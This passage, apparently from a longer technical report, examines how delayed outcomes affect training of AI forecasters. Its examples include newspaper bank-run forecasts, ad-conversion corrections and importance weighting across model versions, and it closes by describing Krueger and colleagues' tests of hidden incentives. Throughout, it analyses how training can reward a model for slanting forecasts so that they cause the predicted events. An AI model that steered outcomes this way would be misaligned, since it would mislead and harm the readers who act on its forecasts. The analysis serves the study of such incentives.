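| 6 months | 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.3% | 0.0005 | 300,000 |
| 12 months | 0.05 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 0.0001 | 5.8 million |
| 18 months | 0.025 | 70.5% | 70.0% | 0.00003 | 100 million |

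After a year, the pull at the accurate forecast is a quarter of what it was, and the gain is about 1/24. Training doesn't compare forecasts in pairs like this, but it learns from the same noisy scores, so the last column roughly shows how much data it would need. A company that publishes a few thousand forecasts a year would probably never train its model to exploit an influence of 0.05.

The six-month half-life is only an assumption, and for some questions, such as those about events that can't be undone, the forecast's effect on the outcome doesn't fade. If the March forecast starts a bank run in its first week and the bank fails, it stays failed even if depositors are calm by June. Suppose the forecast adds five percentage points to the chance of a run in March and has no effect afterwards. If the bank would otherwise probably have survived, its chance of failing within the year is still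 almost five points higher. For such a question, all of the forecast's influence up to the deadline counts.

The resolution delay can also be longer than the time a forecast's influence has to fade. A forecast of June's unemployment rate can affect what employers do that month only until the end of June. The statistics office then takes some weeks to publish the figure. Those weeks lengthen the resolution delay but don't weaken the forecast's influence on the rate, because June is already over.

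### Influence that grows

Some forecasts have hardly any effect at first and a large one later. Suppose the newspaper forecasts a 70% chance that a new type of battery will have a fifth of the market within three years. A few investors read it and fund a factory. The factory makes the batteries cheaper, which attracts more buyers and more investors, so the effect of the early funding keeps growing.

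If the influence strength starts at 0.05 and doubles every year, a longer wait makes the credit for influence much stronger. The best-scoring forecast would be 71.1% for a question that resolved almost at once, 72.5% for one that resolved after a year, and 76.7% for one that resolved after two years. After three years, the influence strength is 0.4 and the best-scoring forecast is 100%, as it is for any influence strength above 0.375 when b = 70%. The true probability would then be 82%, so the forecast would be 18 points too high, yet its expected Brier score would be 0.18, against 0.21 for the honest forecast.

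The formula also covers self-defeating forecasts. With k = −0.2, the best-scoring forecast is 67.1%, so the forecaster gains by moving towards 50%. When b is 50%, moving the forecast slightly in either direction gains nothing, whatever the sign of k. So the reward for influence depends on the question as well as the wait.

### Learning from late scores

The third claim, that late scores slow training, has the most theory behind it. A late score delays learning but doesn't lower the best score a forecaster can eventually reach. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, proves that longer delays do lower the highest total reward a program can get when it sees the state of the world late or its actions take effect late. The newspaper's model has up-to-date news when it makes a forecast, and only its score is late.

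The theory uses the multi-armed bandit model, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only that option's payoff. Suppose the newspaper has ten versions of its forecaster and sends each question to one of them. The payoff is 1 minus the Brier score, so it lies between 0 and 1. Researchers measure the learner's performance by its regret, the total payoff it loses compared with using the best single version for every question. With delayed feedback, the learner must choose versions for new questions before it has seen the payoffs of earlier ones.

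Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds a fixed amount to the regret if each version's average payoff stays the same, but multiplies the regret if the payoffs can change arbitrarily.

For example, suppose the best of ten versions scores 0.1 higher on average than the other nine, there are T = 1,000,000 questions, and each score arrives 1,000 questions later. The learner has no scores during the first 1,000 questions, so it can only spread those questions evenly across the versions. This loses 0.09 per question, or 90 in total, which is the fixed amount. Without any delay, the regret would be about 1,240, because the learner needs to try each version many times. The delay adds about 7% to that.

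This added loss doesn't grow with the total number of questions. If the newspaper answers 1,000 questions a day, a one-year delay spans 365,000 questions and adds about 33,000 to the loss, even if the newspaper continues for ten years.

Not every algorithm keeps the loss from delay this low. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) compared two standard ones in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*. UCB always picks the version that currently looks most promising, and it may keep picking that version for the whole delay before new scores correct it. It might need 20,000 rounds to collect 1,000 scores for each of the ten versions. An algorithm that rotates through all versions and drops one only when it is clearly worse needs about 11,000. They also showed that when delays vary, the added loss depends on the median delay, so a few questions that take decades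 do little harm.

### When payoffs keep changing

Average payoffs might change over time, since one version of the forecaster may do best in calm markets and another in a crisis. Theorists handle this by assuming that an adversary sets every payoff in advance in the way that is worst for the learner. *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin, 2019) shows that regret is then at most of order √(KT + D), apart from a logarithmic factor, where D is the sum of all the delays.

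With ten versions, a million questions and a delay of 1,000 questions, KT is 10 million and D is 1 billion. √(KT + D) is then about 31,800, compared with about 3,160 without delay. Including the constants and the logarithm, Thune and colleagues' bound on the total loss is about 97,000, or at most 0.1 per question. Earlier work had proved a lower limit for fixed delays that matches this bound apart from constants and logarithms, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

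| Delay (at 1,000 questions a day) | Regret if payoffs are stable, with gaps of 0.1 | Regret if an adversary sets the payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,240 | 3,160 |
| 1,000 questions (one day) | 1,330 | 31,800 |
| 365,000 questions (one year) | 34,100 | 604,000 |

These figures leave out constants, so they show only the order of magnitude. A learner could lose at most 1,000,000, so for a one-year delay the guarantee against an adversary is almost worthless.

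The square root comes from a construction that Joulani and colleagues credit to a 2002 paper by Weinberger and Ordentlich. The adversary divides the million questions into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 and picks a version at random to do best in each. By the time the first scores from a block arrive, the block is over, so the learner can only guess which version is best. By luck, some version will do better than average in about √1,000, or 32, more blocks than expected. That is a lead of roughly 32,000 questions, about the same as the figure in the table.

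Joulani and colleagues' own method for changing payoffs runs many copies of an ordinary algorithm in parallel. After a copy makes a choice, it waits for its score while other copies handle the next questions. A delay of 1,000 requires 1,001 copies, so each learns from only about 1,000 questions. The resulting guarantee is of order 100,000, about three times the later figure.

Thune and colleagues also considered varying delays. One of their algorithms ignores any score that arrives after a cutoff, because ignoring a question adds at most 1 to the bound. Suppose 1,000 of the million questions take 500,000 rounds to resolve and the rest resolve immediately. Waiting for every score gives a bound of about 22,600. Ignoring the slow questions gives a bound of about 4,200, with 1,000 from those questions and about 3,160 from the rest. So when only a few outcomes are very late, ignoring them can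 be better, although the learner then gets no information about how well its versions handle slow questions.

A newspaper wouldn't know in advance whether its payoffs are stable. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that starts by assuming stable payoffs. It uses versions that look worse less often but still tries them occasionally, in case they improve. If the scores no longer fit the assumption, it switches to a method designed for payoffs chosen by an adversary. Its regret matches the best possible in both cases, up to logarithmic factors.

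Low regret doesn't always mean good forecasts, because regret only compares the learner with the best single version. Suppose there are two versions, the better one switches every 500 questions, and scores come back after 1,000. A learner without other information about the switches is always learning about a period that has ended. Each version is best half the time, so the learner can have almost no regret and still use the wrong version for half the questions. For a forecaster of banks or elections, this may be a more serious problem than the one-off loss, since financial conditions can change several times during a year-long wait.

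### Missing and pooled scores

The figures for stable payoffs assume that the delay is unrelated to the payoff. When good scores arrive later than bad ones, or the reverse, the scores seen so far are a biased sample. Lancewicki and colleagues' algorithm for this case allows a wider margin of error in every estimate. The loss added by the delay then depends on the slowest scores instead of the median. If the smallest gap between the best version and another is 0.1, the added loss depends on how long 97.5% of the scores take to arrive. If half the scores arrive within a month but 97.5% take a year, the added loss is roughly twelve times larger.

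Learning is harder still if the learner can't tell a missing score from a bad one, as with ad clicks that haven't led to a purchase. In *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020) point out that the best option can look worse than the others for a while if its payoffs take longest. They assume that at most a share m^(−α) of payoffs is still missing after m rounds. After 10,000 rounds, that is up to 1% if α = 0.5 and up to 10% if α = 0.25. With α = 0.5, the delays don't worsen the order of the worst-case regret. With α = 0.25 and ten options, that order rises from about 3,160 to about 56,000 over a million rounds.

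Scores can also arrive pooled. Lancewicki and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Pike-Burke and colleagues in which the learner sees only the sum of the scores that arrive in each round, without knowing which choices produced them. If the scores are stable and the learner knows the average delay, the added loss is on the order of the number of options times that delay, which is 10,000 in the running example.

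Garg and Akash (2019), in *Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback*, studied a version in which each payoff also arrives in pieces over several rounds, like the benefits of a medicine. Their algorithms choose the same option many times in a row, so payoffs from different options mix only at the start and end of each run. The error in the estimated average is then at most the delay divided by the length of the run. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, a run of 100,000 rounds keeps the error to at most 0.01.

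An outcome-scored forecaster normally avoids this problem, because the engineers can match each stored forecast to its outcome. It would return if they trained the model on something like monthly subscription revenue, because no one could tell which forecasts had brought in which subscribers.

### Foreseeing an outcome and causing it

Much of this theory assumes that a forecast can't influence its own outcome. Joulani and colleagues' model fixes each outcome before the forecaster's prediction can affect it, and Thune and colleagues' model fixes every payoff before the first round. The guarantees therefore don't apply directly to a newspaper whose readers act on its forecasts.

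Bandit models with stable payoffs allow forecasts to influence outcomes, but they don't distinguish that influence from other causes of a payoff. Each option just has an average payoff. In the earlier example of bank runs, suppose the algorithm chooses between publishing 70% and publishing 90%, and readers' reactions make the 90% forecasts score better by 0.113 on average. The algorithm will settle on 90%. With a delay of 1,000 forecasts, it loses about 57 points of payoff once, while it chooses blindly between the two. The 90% forecasts would earn the same average payoff if nobody acted on them and 90% of the banks were going to fail anyway.

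These guarantees also require average payoffs to stay the same. If readers trust the newspaper more as its record improves, each accurate-looking forecast makes the next one more influential, so the payoffs depend on what the newspaper published earlier. Regret is then a poor measure, because it compares the learner with what another option would have earned in the same rounds. If the newspaper had published that option from the start, readers would have behaved differently and the payoffs in those rounds would have been different.

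## Which outcomes come back first, and how does that skew training?

When a newspaper forecasts whether banks will survive the year, the failures come in first, so engineers who train on the forecasts that have resolved so far will see too many failures. Most known corrections for this bias come from advertising.

### A click without a purchase

Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) found in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* that 30% of the purchases in Criteo's public records came within an hour of the click, about half took more than a day, and 13% took more than two weeks. If engineers count every recent click without a purchase as "no", the model's forecasts will be too low. If they leave those clicks out, the model trains mostly on purchases.

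In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle separately modeled the probability p that a person will ever buy and the daily rate λ at which eventual buyers do so. Both depend on details such as the ad and the website. Chapelle assumed that waiting times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the time an eventual buyer has already waited doesn't change her chance of buying today. With λ = 0.2, the average wait is five days.

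Engineers then look for the p and λ that make the observed records most probable. A click followed by a purchase after d days contributes

p λ e^(−λd),

and a click with no purchase after a days contributes

1 − p + p e^(−λa).

In the second expression, 1 − p covers people who will never buy, and p e^(−λa) covers people who will buy but take longer than a days. The model is trained to maximize the likelihood, which is the product of the contributions of all the clicks.

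For example, if p is 20% and the average wait is five days, a person who hasn't bought after one day still has a 17% chance of buying. The chance falls to 8% after five days and 0.5% after twenty. So the model learns little from a day-old click without a purchase and treats a twenty-day-old one as almost certainly a no. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) uses the same two-part model in experiments that choose between options while results are still coming in.

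Real waiting times aren't exponential, though. Yasui and colleagues found a 24-hour cycle in the Criteo data, because people shop more at certain hours, and the pattern differed between ad campaigns. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) estimates the shape of the waiting-time distribution from the data, and its predictions were better than those of Chapelle's model on a real dataset.

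Chapelle's model is also slow to fit. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, start with the simple model that counts every click without a purchase yet as a no, then correct its estimate. If 6% of the clicks of a certain age have led to a purchase, and 60% of purchases normally happen by that age, the true rate is about 10%.

### Waiting and reweighting

Engineers can avoid most of the ambiguity by waiting a fixed time before they label a click. In *Follow the Prophet*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2021) tested waits of different lengths in a simulation with 60 days of Criteo data, using the last 20 days as the test. The model updated every hour and then predicted the next hour's clicks.

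They also built a method that trains five models, each with a different wait, and combines their predictions. A separate network learns which model to rely on for each click by imitating the "prophet", a model trained on complete outcomes.

| Wait before labelling | Share of purchases that have arrived | How often this wait's model came closest to the prophet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 60% | 9% |
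| 7 days | 80% | 18% |
| 14 days | 90% | 24% |
| 21 days | 95% | 24% |
| 30 days | 100% | 25% |

The combined method did best in the test, and a single, well-chosen wait came second. It beat the weights that Yasui and colleagues proposed, although those weights weren't designed for constant updating. But waiting makes the training data older. Yasui and colleagues note that labelling about 90% of the Criteo clicks correctly takes at least two weeks, and that new campaigns, new products and special events change buying rates in the meantime.

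Their own method uses recent clicks and gives each one a weight. An observed purchase gets the weight

1 / (probability that an eventual purchase has arrived by now),

and a click without a purchase gets the probability that it will never lead to one. Out of 1,000 clicks, suppose 100 people will eventually buy and 60 have already done so. Each of the 60 purchases gets a weight of 1.67, and each of the other 940 clicks gets a weight of 0.96. The weighted totals are 100 purchases and 900 noes, as they should be.

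The engineers don't know these probabilities, so they estimate them from past data. They pick an earlier date, pretend training happened then, and check which purchases they would have missed. This works if people take about as long to buy now as they did then.

Buyers who decide quickly also show up in fresh data much more often than hesitant ones, as Saito, Morishita and Yasui (2020) point out in *Dual Learning Algorithm for Delayed Conversions*. Their method trains two models in turn, one to predict who will buy and one to predict whose purchase would have arrived by now, and uses each to correct the other.

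The paper tests the new method only on simulated data, with 100,000 clicks. Chapelle's model did better when the waits were exponentially distributed. When they were normally distributed, the new method did clearly better for training periods of up to two days, but its advantage was much smaller at four days. The weights can also add a lot of noise, since a purchase that had only a 5% chance of arriving by then counts twenty times.

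### Correcting the label later

Another option is to label every case "no" immediately and correct it when a yes arrives. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) describes doing this at Twitter with a model that predicted clicks on video ads. Twitter wanted fresh data because even a five-minute delay in updating the model could do a lot of harm. The system trained on each ad as a no as soon as it appeared, then trained on it again as a yes if the user clicked later.

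Every eventual yes therefore appears twice, once with each label. If the true rate is 30%, then 1,000 ads produce 1,000 noes and 300 yeses, so the model learns a rate of 300/1,300, or 23%. Dividing that rate by one minus itself gives the true 30%. Ktena and colleagues compared this correction with four other loss functions, including Chapelle's. In live tests, their best methods earned 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests than a model that didn't correct for the false noes.

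Training again on a corrected example doesn't remove what the model learned from the wrong label. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, try to remove it directly. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples changed. (This has nothing to do with a forecast's influence on its outcome.) When purchases arrive for clicks that the model had learned as noes, the update is

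Δw ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ [∇L(click as no) − ∇L(click as yes)].

L is the training loss, n is the number of training examples, and the sum runs over the clicks whose labels changed. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its inverse converts a small change in the training data into the resulting change in the model's parameters w. Ding and colleagues' update took 14.8 seconds, compared with 1,351 seconds to train the model originally.

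The training data were 3 million Criteo clicks from 14 days, and the test data came from one later day. The table shows the results with a 14-day gap between the end of training and the test. The ranking score is the chance that the model gives a random purchase a higher probability than a random non-purchase. The log loss measures how accurate the probabilities themselves are. The table also includes a method by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), which trains a second model to predict which clicks labeled as non-purchases will later turn into purchases.

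| Method | Ranking score (higher is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.8369 | 0.4114 |
| Chapelle | 0.8351 | 0.4076 |
| Yasui and colleagues | 0.8385 | 0.3965 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.8345 | 0.3954 |
| Ding and colleagues | 0.8420 | 0.3938 |
| Full retraining with the new labels | 0.8453 | 0.3860 |

Two of the older corrections ranked clicks worse than no correction, but every method improved the log loss, which matters more for a forecaster because its probabilities need to be right. On log loss, Ding and colleagues' method closed 69% of the gap between no correction and full retraining, and Wang and colleagues' method closed 63%.

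The comparison also favours the newer method because it uses purchases that arrived during the 14-day gap, which the older corrections had to estimate. Even full retraining labels a click as negative if no purchase has arrived by the test date. So relabelling and influence functions can fix wrong labels once the outcomes arrive, but they can't help with cases whose outcomes are still unknown.

More recent work deals with outcomes that keep changing. Chapelle's model assumes, as Safari and colleagues note, that a purchase can't be undone. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) covers net conversions, which exclude refunded purchases, so an outcome can change from yes back to no. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) predicts the value of the sales that follow a click. A forecast of an economic statistic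 has a similar problem if the statistics office later revises the figure.

### Questions with a deadline

Forecasting questions often take the form "will X happen by this date?" Such a question can resolve yes at any time before the deadline, but it normally can't resolve no until the deadline has passed.

Suppose a newspaper opens 1,000 twelve-month questions every month, and 30% of the events they ask about happen before the deadline. Each month, about 2.9% of the questions still open resolve yes (a constant hazard). After 18 months, the newspaper has opened 18,000 questions, in monthly batches that are between 1 and 18 months old.

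Seven of the batches have reached their deadlines. They contain 2,100 yeses and 4,900 noes, so 30% are yes. The other eleven have produced 1,756 yeses and no noes. If the engineers train only on resolved questions, they have 3,856 yeses out of 8,756, or 44%. If they count every unresolved question as a no, they have 3,856 yeses out of 18,000, or 21%.

| Months of collecting questions | Yes rate among resolved questions | Yes rate with unresolved questions counted as no | Questions past their deadline (yes rate 30%) |
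| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| 12 | 75% | 17% | 1,000 |
| 18 | 44% | 21% | 7,000 |
| 36 | 35% | 26% | 25,000 |
| 60 | 32% | 27% | 49,000 |

The error shrinks as complete batches pile up, but after five years it is still two to three points in each direction.

The error also depends on when the events happen. If all the yeses came in the first month, training after 18 months on resolved questions alone would give 52%, while counting unresolved questions as noes would give the correct 30%. If they all came in the last month, training on resolved questions alone would give the correct 30%, while counting unresolved questions as noes would give 12%. Elections and other events with a fixed date don't cause this problem, because yes and no answers arrive at the same time.

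A question's wording determines which answer can come early. "Will the bank still be open in a year?" can resolve no at any time but yes only at the deadline, while the reverse is true of "Will the bank close within a year?" A model trained on resolved questions of both kinds would learn to expect change too often, but not to say yes too often.

The simplest fix is to use a question only after its deadline, even if the answer came earlier. This gives the correct 30% and requires no assumption about timing. But after 18 months it leaves the newspaper with 7,000 questions, and the newest is a year old.

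The engineers could also estimate the yes rate month by month. All 18,000 questions have completed their first month, and 527 (2.9%) resolved yes during it. Only seven batches have completed their twelfth month. Of their 5,048 questions still open at the start of that month, 148 resolved yes, again 2.9%. If 2.9% of open questions resolve yes each month, 30% will resolve yes within twelve months. This method uses every question and works for any pattern of timing, as long as newer questions resolve yes at the same rate as older ones did at the same age.

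Advertisers build models in a similar way. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* trains separate models for early and late purchases, so the models for the first days can learn from recent clicks while the others learn from older ones. Tejera Vicente and colleagues group the Criteo purchases by delay, using ranges of 0 to 1, 1 to 4, 4 to 8, and 8 to 12 days.

Twitter's relabelling method would also work here, but only on recent data. In the eighteenth month, the newspaper would add 1,000 new questions as noes and 300 yeses from the twelve latest batches, and the correction for duplicates would give a yes rate of 30%. If it pooled the data from all 18 months, the same correction would give 21%, because the early months had few older questions that could resolve yes.

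### Test questions with the same skew

A test set made of resolved questions can have the same problem. On the newspaper's 8,756 resolved questions, a model that always forecasts 44% gets a better Brier score (0.246) than one that always forecasts 30% (0.266). Once all 18,000 questions have resolved, the ranking reverses, and the 30% model scores 0.210 against 0.230 for the 44% model.

A model can also learn a shortcut from such a collection. If the engineers gather resolved questions in October 2026, any question in the newspaper's collection with a later deadline, such as March 2027, must have the answer yes because the event has already happened. Training would reward a model for giving high probabilities to questions with the latest deadlines, whatever their subject, and hiding later news from the model wouldn't prevent this.

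Most language-model forecasters of 2025 and 2026 learned from questions that had already resolved. Their training data probably have this skew if their makers used every question that had an answer, but don't if the makers selected questions by deadline.

### Outcomes that FutureWorld couldn't find

FutureWorld, a live training system by Han and colleagues, avoids most of the early-yes problem by training on next-day questions and looking up all the answers at the same time. But over five days, the software couldn't find the outcomes of 35.65% of the questions on schedule, on average. Some websites hadn't published the result yet, and some events had been postponed or cancelled.

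The software drops these questions permanently. With 500 questions a day and four answers to each, it discards about 700 answers a day. Han and colleagues say that some of the outcomes could become available on later days, and they list longer delays as a limitation that future work should address. For a separate benchmark, used to test models rather than train them, they look up the outcomes two days after releasing the questions so that more will have resolved.

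Dropping questions wastes data, but it skews training only if the dropped questions tend to have different answers from the rest. For example, a website might report a merger on the day it happens but publish nothing if it doesn't happen. Suppose 30% of a day's 500 questions should resolve yes, but only 20% of the dropped ones should. Then 36% of the remaining questions would resolve yes. The engineers could check for this by looking up the dropped questions a week later.

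### Influence that works quickly

A forecast can change when an event happens as well as whether it happens. If it brings the event forward, the question resolves sooner and is more likely to be in the data for the next update. Early training data is therefore likely to overrepresent influence that acts quickly relative to influence that acts slowly. This is an inference from how outcomes arrive, not an experimental result.

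Suppose the newspaper publishes a 70% chance of failure for each of 1,000 banks and a 50% chance for each of another 1,000, and 300 banks in each group fail within the year. The 70% forecasts frighten depositors, so some banks fail sooner, and 200 banks in that group fail in the first three months, compared with 85 in the other group.

After three months, every question that has resolved is about a bank that failed. The 70% forecasts score 0.09 on these questions and the 50% forecasts score 0.25 (lower is better), so training on them favours 70%. This would happen even if the forecasts had no influence on failures, but the extra early failures strengthen the effect. In simple reinforcement learning, the total credit for the 70% forecasts is the number of them scored times their advantage over the average score. That is 6.8 if 85 banks fail in each group, and 9.5 if 200 fail in the 70% group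 and 85 in the other. At the end of the year, the 70% forecasts average 0.37 and the 50% forecasts 0.25, so the complete results favour 50%.

Forecasts that prevent events get their scores late. If a 70% forecast that a bank will fail prompts a regulator to rescue it, the question stays open until the deadline, when the forecast gets a bad score of 0.49. Early data would include banks that a forecast helped bring down but not banks that it helped save. A model updated on those data would learn that alarming forecasts score well.

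A forecast's slow effects are missing from early data for the same reason. In the battery example, if the factory that the forecast helped to fund takes two years to affect sales, no update during that time will include the effect. If the engineers drop late outcomes, as FutureWorld does, the model will never get credit for that effect.

The corrections used in advertising could make this worse. After six months with a constant hazard, about 54% of the year's yeses should have arrived. If the newspaper's forecasts brought all the failures forward into the first six months, the observed rate would already be 30%. Dividing it by 54%, as Safari and colleagues' correction would, gives an estimate of 55%, well above the true 30%. To avoid this, the engineers would have to include the published forecast among the things that affect the waiting time. More generally, Saito and colleagues require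 the model to have all the information that affects both the outcome and how soon it arrives. The decisive buyers in their simulation are the closest tested parallel to fast influence, although the model's predictions don't make any of them buy sooner.

Holding back every early answer until the question's deadline removes the extra credit for speed, because each question then counts once and at the same age. A forecast can still get credit for moving an event from after the deadline to before it, because that changes the answer. Waiting also means that the model learns nothing from a twelve-month forecast until a year after making it.

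## What happens to the credit when the model has been updated in the meantime?

Suppose the newspaper publishes its bank forecasts in March with version A of its model and replaces A with version B in the summer. When the results arrive in December, the engineers are training version C. Assigning credit means changing a model's parameters. Nobody uses A's parameters any more, so any credit for A's forecasts goes to C.

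What C learns depends on how the engineers use the outcomes. If they replay A's stored forecasts, C can get nearly all of A's reward for influence. If they train only on labels or re-ask the questions, C learns from outcomes that A influenced but normally gets no reward for influencing anything, though it may if its answers are much the same as A's.

### Weighting an old version's forecasts

Reinforcement learning normally trains a model on answers it has just given. A's stored forecasts are a skewed sample for training C, because C would have answered differently. For example, A might have answered a certain kind of bank question with 50%, 70% or 90%, while later training has made C much more likely to answer 70%.

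| Forecast | A's probability of giving it | C's probability of giving it | Weight | Number in 1,000 of A's records | Number after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 200 | 240 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.8 | 400 | 720 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 400 | 40 |

Without a correction, C would train on 400 answers of 90%, although it would have given only 40 itself. The usual correction is an importance weight, which is the current model's probability of giving the stored answer divided by the old model's probability. The engineers multiply each record's update by its weight:

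Δw = α × [π_C(p) / π_A(p)] × (R − R̄) ∇ log π_C(p).

The earlier model A gave the answer p with probability π_A(p). Weighting each record by π_C(p)/π_A(p) cancels π_A, so on average the weighted records have the same mix of answers that the updated model C would have given.

The weights also preserve the credit for influence, because the stored reward already reflects what readers did in March. In the earlier example with b = 70% and k = 0.2, a published forecast of 76.7% scores best. With exact weights, C gets the same average push towards 76.7% as if it had published the forecasts itself and seen the outcomes at once. This assumes that readers would react to C as they did to A, since the weights correct for changes in the model but can't correct for changes in the readers.

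The engineers also need A's probability for each answer, so they must save it in March or keep a copy of A. If A never gave a particular answer, there are no records of it to weight. Large weights also make training noisy. If A gave an answer 1% of the time and C gives it 60% of the time, each record of that answer counts 60 times. This is worse for language models, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If C is 1% more likely than A to write each token of a 500-token answer, the weight is about 145, and if C is 1% less likely, it is about 0.007.

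### Shrinking the credit for answers that became more common

In *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP*, Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov (2023) accept some bias to deal with large weights. They study programs that take a series of actions and observe the resulting losses only after a delay.

Such a program sees the cost of the action it took and of no other. The standard estimate therefore divides the cost by the probability of taking that action. An action that the program takes 10% of the time counts ten times whenever it comes up, which is right on average. If the program has since become much more likely to take that action, a few noisy records have a large effect on what it does now. The delay-adapted estimator multiplies each estimate by

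r = π_old(a) / max{π_old(a), π_new(a)}.

This ratio is 1 if the action has become less likely and below 1 if it has become more likely. For the bank forecasts, r is 0.83 for 50%, 0.56 for 70% and 1 for 90%.

The drawback is a bias. Suppose 70% of the banks fail whatever the newspaper publishes, and the loss for each forecast is its Brier score.

| Forecast | True average cost | Average estimate with r |
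| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.208 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.117 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Because r shrinks losses towards zero, an answer that the model has recently started to give more often looks better than it is. The estimated advantage of 70% over 90% is 0.133, when the true advantage is 0.04, and C's average loss is estimated at 0.144 instead of 0.221.

Lancewicki and colleagues prove that this added bias is at most the total change in the model's probabilities during the delay, times the largest possible loss. Here the probabilities changed by 0.04, 0.32 and 0.36, so the limit is 0.72, compared with an actual bias of 0.077. The estimator adds no bias over a year's delay if the model doesn't change, but it can add a lot within a week if the model has a single large update.

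They also add a bonus, scaled by the same ratio, that encourages the program to keep exploring. With the bonus, the total loss grows with the total delay at the slowest possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the length of the task. For a single decision, the bound on the loss has the same order as Thune and colleagues' bound for payoffs set by an adversary.

Lancewicki and colleagues also built the idea into proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can change a model. Their version divides by the old model's probability or the current model's, whichever is larger. At the start of an update, this turns a weight of 1.8 into 1 and leaves a weight of 0.1 unchanged. The newspaper's 1,000 records would then count as 200, 400 and 40. The cap cuts the credit for accuracy and the credit for influence by the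 same factor, so it doesn't remove the reward for steering.

They tested the method on eight simulated robot-control tasks, with 5 million time steps of training and a delay of 100,000 steps. It beat PPO with ordinary importance weights on at least four tasks and did about as well on the others, except for one very noisy task. On a swimming task, a delay of 10,000 steps made no significant difference, but longer delays lowered the performance of both methods. A third program, which treated old records as if the current model had produced them, kept swinging between high and low rewards.

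The delay in the main test was only 2% of the training run. If a newspaper kept retraining during a year-long wait for an outcome, its model could change much more, and capping the weights would then discard more of the credit.

### Inheriting an outcome without the reward

Label-only training and re-asking don't need importance weights, because neither one trains on A's answer, but A's influence still reaches C through the outcome.

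Suppose replay has trained A to give the best-scoring forecast in the example, 76.7%. Publishing it moves the true probability from 70% to 71.3%. In December, the engineers re-ask C many such questions. The outcomes are fixed by then, and 71.3% of the events have happened, so an answer of 71.3% gets the best average Brier score, 0.2045, compared with 0.2073 for repeating A's 76.7%. Label-only training also moves C towards 71.3%.

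The newspaper then publishes C's forecasts, and the pattern repeats when those resolve. Version E is the model in training at that point.

| Version | What it learned from | Forecast | True probability after publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Replay of its own published forecasts | 76.7% | 71.3% |
| C | Outcomes that followed A's forecasts | 71.3% | 70.3% |
| E | Outcomes that followed C's forecasts | 70.3% | 70.1% |

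A's influence remains in C's training data as 1.3 extra percentage points. But the reward for exaggerating is gone, and each new version in the table keeps only a fifth of the previous one's error. Retraining every month wouldn't speed this up, because if questions take nine months to resolve, the newest outcomes available in January come from forecasts that the newspaper published the previous April.

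The error fades only because this example has one forecast that stays accurate after publication. The bank-run formula of Oesterheld and colleagues has three such forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose replay has pushed A to the best-scoring forecast, 100%, and runs therefore happen at 94.6% of the banks. C learns to forecast 94.6%, and publishing that forecast lowers the rate to 92.6%. The next version to learn from those outcomes forecasts 92.6%, and the rate falls to 91.5%. The rate keeps falling towards 90% and stops there.

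None of these later versions gets any reward for causing a run, but they sustain a panic that A started. The newspaper can't see this in the scores, because forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well.

A small push from replay can change where a forecast ends up, because forecasts that start above 60% drift up to 90% and those that start below it drift down to 10%. Engineers who switched from replay to re-asking after A would stop rewarding influence, but they would also lock in the effect it had already had.

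### How similar answers pass credit on

C can also get rewarded for A's influence because C is a later version of A and tends to give the same answers. Suppose A published a 90% chance of a run for half of a large group of similar banks and 70% for the other half, because of an irrelevant detail such as whether a bank is named after a city. Under the same formula, runs then occur at 90% of the first half and 71.8% of the second.

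C has the same habit, and it gives the same answer as A 95% of the time when the engineers re-ask the questions. Its 90% answers get an average Brier score of 0.097 and its 70% answers get 0.199, so the 90% answers look better by 0.102. The difference would be 0.113 if the engineers replayed A's published forecasts, and less than 0.004 if C's answers were unrelated to A's.

C's answers came too late to cause any runs. They score well because A's similar answers caused runs at the same banks. A training method that compares answers across different questions would make 90% answers more common in general. A method that compares several answers to the same question, as FutureWorld's does, would train C to repeat A's answer about each bank.

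### A test against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training can accidentally reward this kind of influence. The learners they studied get credit only for their current score, so the learners should have no reason to make later scores easier to earn.

In one test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes zero in the next round. The model can accept a worse score now to make the next round more predictable. Over many rounds, this improves its total score if the other number's variance is above 0.25.

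Another test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

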